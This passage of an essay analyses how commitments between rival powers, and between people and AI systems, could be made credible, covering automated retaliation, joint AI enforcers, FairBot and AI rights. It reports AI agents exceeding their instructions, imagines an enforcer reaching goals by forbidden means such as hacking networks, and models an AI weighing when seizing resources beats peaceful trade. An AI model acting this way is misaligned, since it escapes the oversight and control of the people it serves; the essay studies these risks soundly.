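Threats to punish a breach are often hard to believe because carrying them out would also hurt the side that made them. Forethought suggests that governments could leave retaliation to AI systems programmed to carry it out even when it no longer served any purpose. The Soviet Union built a crude forerunner, Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if an attack had killed its leaders. An AI version could match its response to the size of the breach.

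A government could also use such a device on itself. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that cuts power to a country's military data centres if that country launches a first strike. Unlike a deposit in escrow, this penalty wouldn't depend on a host country being brave enough to impose it. But the rival would have to inspect the switch and confirm that the country had no other data centres it could use instead.

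A device can't deter people who don't know about it, yet the Soviet Union hardly mentioned Dead Hand to outsiders. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might bind themselves, adds that simple devices are easy to check but can't represent complicated terms, so they suit threats of destruction better than agreements to trade or share. This is worrying because an extortionist could use them. Complicated commitments suit cooperation better than threats, because the other party must put effort into verifying them, and the target of a threat has little reason to do so.

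False alarms are the greatest danger. Suppose a breach would do 100 units of damage and has a 5% chance of happening each year, for an average yearly loss of 5. An automatic device cuts that chance to 1% but has a 2% yearly chance of retaliating by mistake. The average loss rises to 7 if a mistaken retaliation does 300 units of damage, but falls to 1.4 if it does only 20. Nuclear warning systems have registered unusual weather as an attack, so automatic responses should be small and easy to reverse, at least until the device has a long track record. A human override would help catch mistakes, but it would also revive the rival's doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Hammond and colleagues note that AI commitments could be impossible to stop when the stakes are high.

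Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The owner would have a reason to fool its own weapons into detecting an attack, and the enemy would have a reason to hide a real one. A weapon that stops working outside its owner's borders would be harder to fool because it only needs to detect its own location. But restricting some weapons reassures a rival only if the owner couldn't win with its unrestricted ones.

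### Building an enforcer together

Forethought's most ambitious suggestion is that the United States and China jointly build an impartial military force strong enough to stop either of them from breaking their agreement. AI systems bound to the agreement's terms would run the force. A world police force has never been feasible because whoever captured it could dominate everyone else. Forethought thinks AI systems designed by both sides could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

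The more likely a power is to win a race, the safer an enforcer would have to be for the power to accept it instead. In the example of the two powers, an even split scores 3.7 on the logarithmic scale and a race at even odds scores 2. If the rival captured the enforcer, or the enforcer escaped everyone's control, a power would be left with almost nothing and score 0. The power should still prefer an enforced split to the race unless it thinks the chance of such a failure is above about 46%. But if it has a 90% chance of winning the race, the race scores 3.6, and it should accept no more than about a 3% chance of failure.

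The parties could gradually hand authority to a joint AI system. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares mention that two superintelligent systems could supervise the building of a third and transfer power to it in small steps. Governments might first let a joint system sort incident reports, then let it decide minor disputes. But good behaviour in a minor role is weak evidence of how the system would behave if it controlled an army.

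A joint system could also only judge whether each party intends to keep its word and leave punishment to the parties, so there would be less to gain from capturing the system. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a judge of AI systems would probably need far more computing power than the systems it judged, and even that might not be enough. People, for example, have billions of neurons but still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302.

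Rivals could instead develop the most advanced AI together, as Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed in 2025. If both received each new model at the same time, neither could use it to pull ahead, and each would have its own engineers on the project. Chips with built-in supervision could help show that nobody was running a competing project elsewhere. But a partner could copy the model, leave and continue alone. Equal access also wouldn't make them equally powerful, because a country with three times as many data centres could run three times as many copies.

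Forethought compares joint projects to the early European Union, whose members merged functions such as trade policy partly to make war between them harder to imagine. But those countries merged step by step, and an intelligence explosion might leave the United States and China only a few years.

### What the incidents of 2026 imply

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents exceeded their instructions in 2026, even though the companies had far better access to them than any foreign inspector would get. So a rival government has little reason to believe an assurance that an AI enforcer will always stay within the treaty's terms.

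An agent that reaches a permitted goal by forbidden means would be a particularly dangerous enforcer. If asked to find violations, it might break into a government's networks, and that government could reasonably treat this as an attack. Adding more copies of the same model as guards may not help much, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

A reliable enforcer may still be possible despite these incidents. Engineers could give it a much narrower task and fewer permissions than a general-purpose agent, and they can learn from failures that come to light early. For now, though, the incidents are a reason to prefer roles in which failure does limited harm. An armed enforcer that misjudges an order could start the war it was meant to prevent, whereas a treaty-following agent that fails to refuse an order leaves the parties roughly where they would have been without it, provided they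 weren't relying on it.

### Bad terms that nobody can change

Even an enforcer that worked perfectly would enforce any mistakes its designers had written into it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to compress a century of progress into a decade, which would leave little time to think. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the decision would have been quite different and much riskier if it had been made within 24 hours. Governments might therefore rush to write terms that machines would then apply for generations.

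The parties need some way to correct those terms, but they could also use it to escape them. Suppose that five powers control the rules and each has an independent 80% chance of supporting a necessary correction. If all five must agree, the correction has only a 33% chance of passing. If three are enough, it has a 94% chance, but three powers could also rewrite the rules to suit themselves.

Aarne and Petrie's basic design for chips combines the two methods. All the major participants must approve a new rule, but each set of rules expires after a period such as three months unless a majority renews it. One participant can therefore block a change but can't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to renew the rules. The chips could also always permit some basic uses, regardless of later rules, which would limit the harm from a bad rule or a captured rule-making body. But a majority might deliberately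 let a good rule expire, so agreements that protect a minority should require more than a majority to remove that protection.

### Programs that can read each other's code

All these enforcers work from outside the promise, by punishing or blocking a breach. A party could also make its promise believable by letting the other party read exactly how it will decide. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the prison terms that Yudkowsky and Soares use. Two prisoners each get two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, that prisoner gets one year and the other gets four. If they have no way to bind themselves to stay silent, both inform.

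In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz asked what would happen if each player submitted a program that could read the other's program before choosing. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes his idea, which he called program equilibrium. Suppose both prisoners submit this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, stay silent. Otherwise, inform." Both programs then stay silent, and each prisoner gets two years. A prisoner who submits anything else makes the other program inform, and so gets at least three years. Neither prisoner can gain by switching to a different program, even though they play only once and nobody can punish them afterwards.

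But a single misplaced comma would make the programs differ, and both would inform. In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a more flexible program called FairBot. It stays silent if it can prove that the other program will stay silent when facing it, and otherwise informs:

| FairBot's opponent | FairBot | Opponent | Years for FairBot | Years for opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
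| Another FairBot, written differently | Silent | Silent | 2 | 2 |
| A program that always stays silent | Silent | Silent | 2 | 2 |
| A program that always informs | Informs | Informs | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, both FairBots stay silent even though their reasoning looks circular, with each waiting for proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if one can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then the statement has a proof. If there were a proof that both FairBots stay silent, both would find it and stay silent, which would make the statement true. Such a proof therefore exists, and both programs can find it if they search for long enough.

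People and states can't use this method because nobody can read a government's future decisions the way a program reads code, and a new cabinet can change them. A country could pass a law that lifts its limits on AI training as soon as a rival lifts its own, but its legislature could repeal that law the next day. Today's AI systems aren't much better suited. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. A party could also change its system after the inspection, or set up a second one elsewhere beforehand with different instructions.

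*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that advanced AI systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to interpret, because others would then be more willing to trade with them. If so, the first very capable systems would be poor at making binding promises, and the improvement in their successors would come too late for agreements about the first systems.

### Would a superintelligence keep an old promise?

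An AI system could also be a party to an agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. It offers to spend a large part of the universe's resources on a wonderful future for humanity if people let it grow into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should refuse, because the AI wouldn't keep its word.

They first argue that the AI probably won't value promises for their own sake. People evolved a general dislike of cheating because our ancestors dealt with the same neighbours repeatedly, and a simple instinct was easier to evolve than the ability to calculate when honesty is beneficial. Training an AI is a different process and is unlikely to produce the same instinct. The AI also wouldn't have a practical reason to keep its promise, because nobody could punish it once it was a superintelligence. People would then be in the position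 of the party that performs first in Hobbes's bargain.

A shared danger wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a reckless competitor is two months away from building another superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. Both would then gain from a deal, and perhaps the AI could bind itself to keep it. But people still couldn't tell whether the AI had done so, was lying, or was wrong about what it would later want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The purchase makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80%, and a clever dealer who notices that the buyer can't tell working cars from broken ones will bring out the broken ones. The AI could supply tools for reading its mind, but people would have to trust those tools.

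The argument is strongest if one system suddenly becomes far more powerful than everyone else. If several AI systems of similar strength needed each other's cooperation, one that betrayed humanity might lose the others' trust. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by arguing that an AI could keep its promises only to those able to detect cheating, and the other systems might know this. Their claim about honour is also a prediction that nobody can test yet. Developers train models to be honest, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems may keep deals. But they regard the later superintelligence as practically a different person, no more bound by the promise than an adult is by one made at age four. A deal that both sides complete while the AI is still weak is therefore much safer than one that depends on its later gratitude.

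### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful about agreements with AI systems that aren't yet all-powerful. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) argues that the law should let such systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Without these rights, people can switch off or retrain an AI whenever they like, so an AI with its own goals may have little to gain from peace. The rights would let people and AI systems trade, which would give both sides future gains to protect.

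In an invented example, an AI has a 50% chance of seizing resources worth 60 and gets nothing if it fails, so an attempt is worth 30 on average. If the AI can't own anything, peace is worth 0 to it, so it makes the attempt. If it can earn and keep 10 a year by trading, peace is worth 90 at a discount factor of 0.9, which gives it a strong reason to continue trading.

But if the AI later has a 95% chance of seizing resources worth 200, an attempt has an expected value of 190, and the same contracts no longer deter it. Property rights could make this happen sooner, because an AI could use its earnings to buy computing power. A court can't enforce a contract against a party that can overpower the state, so the case for rights is strongest while AI systems are capable enough to matter but still depend on human institutions.

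It is also unclear who would be party to the agreement. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that anyone can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may not have a lasting reputation to protect. Similarly, if a thousand copies of a model negotiate a contract and one breaks it, a court would have to decide whether the other 999 owe damages.

Existing law won't enforce a company's promise to an AI, so one proposal relies on contracts between people, which the law does enforce. A company that wanted to pay an AI system for behaving safely, or for revealing that its goals differ from its developers', would sign a contract with several people whom the AI has reason to trust. They would promise to use the money as the AI had agreed. If five people each hold a fifth of the payment and each has an independent 60% chance of keeping their word, the AI can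 expect 60% of the payment on average, and the chance that it gets nothing is only about 1%.

The AI would still have to believe that the contract and the people exist. The company controls what the AI is told and could invent both for a test, so the AI may find the offer no more credible than people find the AI's own promises. People have also made false promises to AI systems before, which makes new offers harder to believe. In 2024, for example, some users promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer and never meant to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't promise AI systems anything they don't intend to deliver, even for research. A company that wanted its offers believed could begin by making small payments promptly and in public, so that later models would have some record to judge it by.
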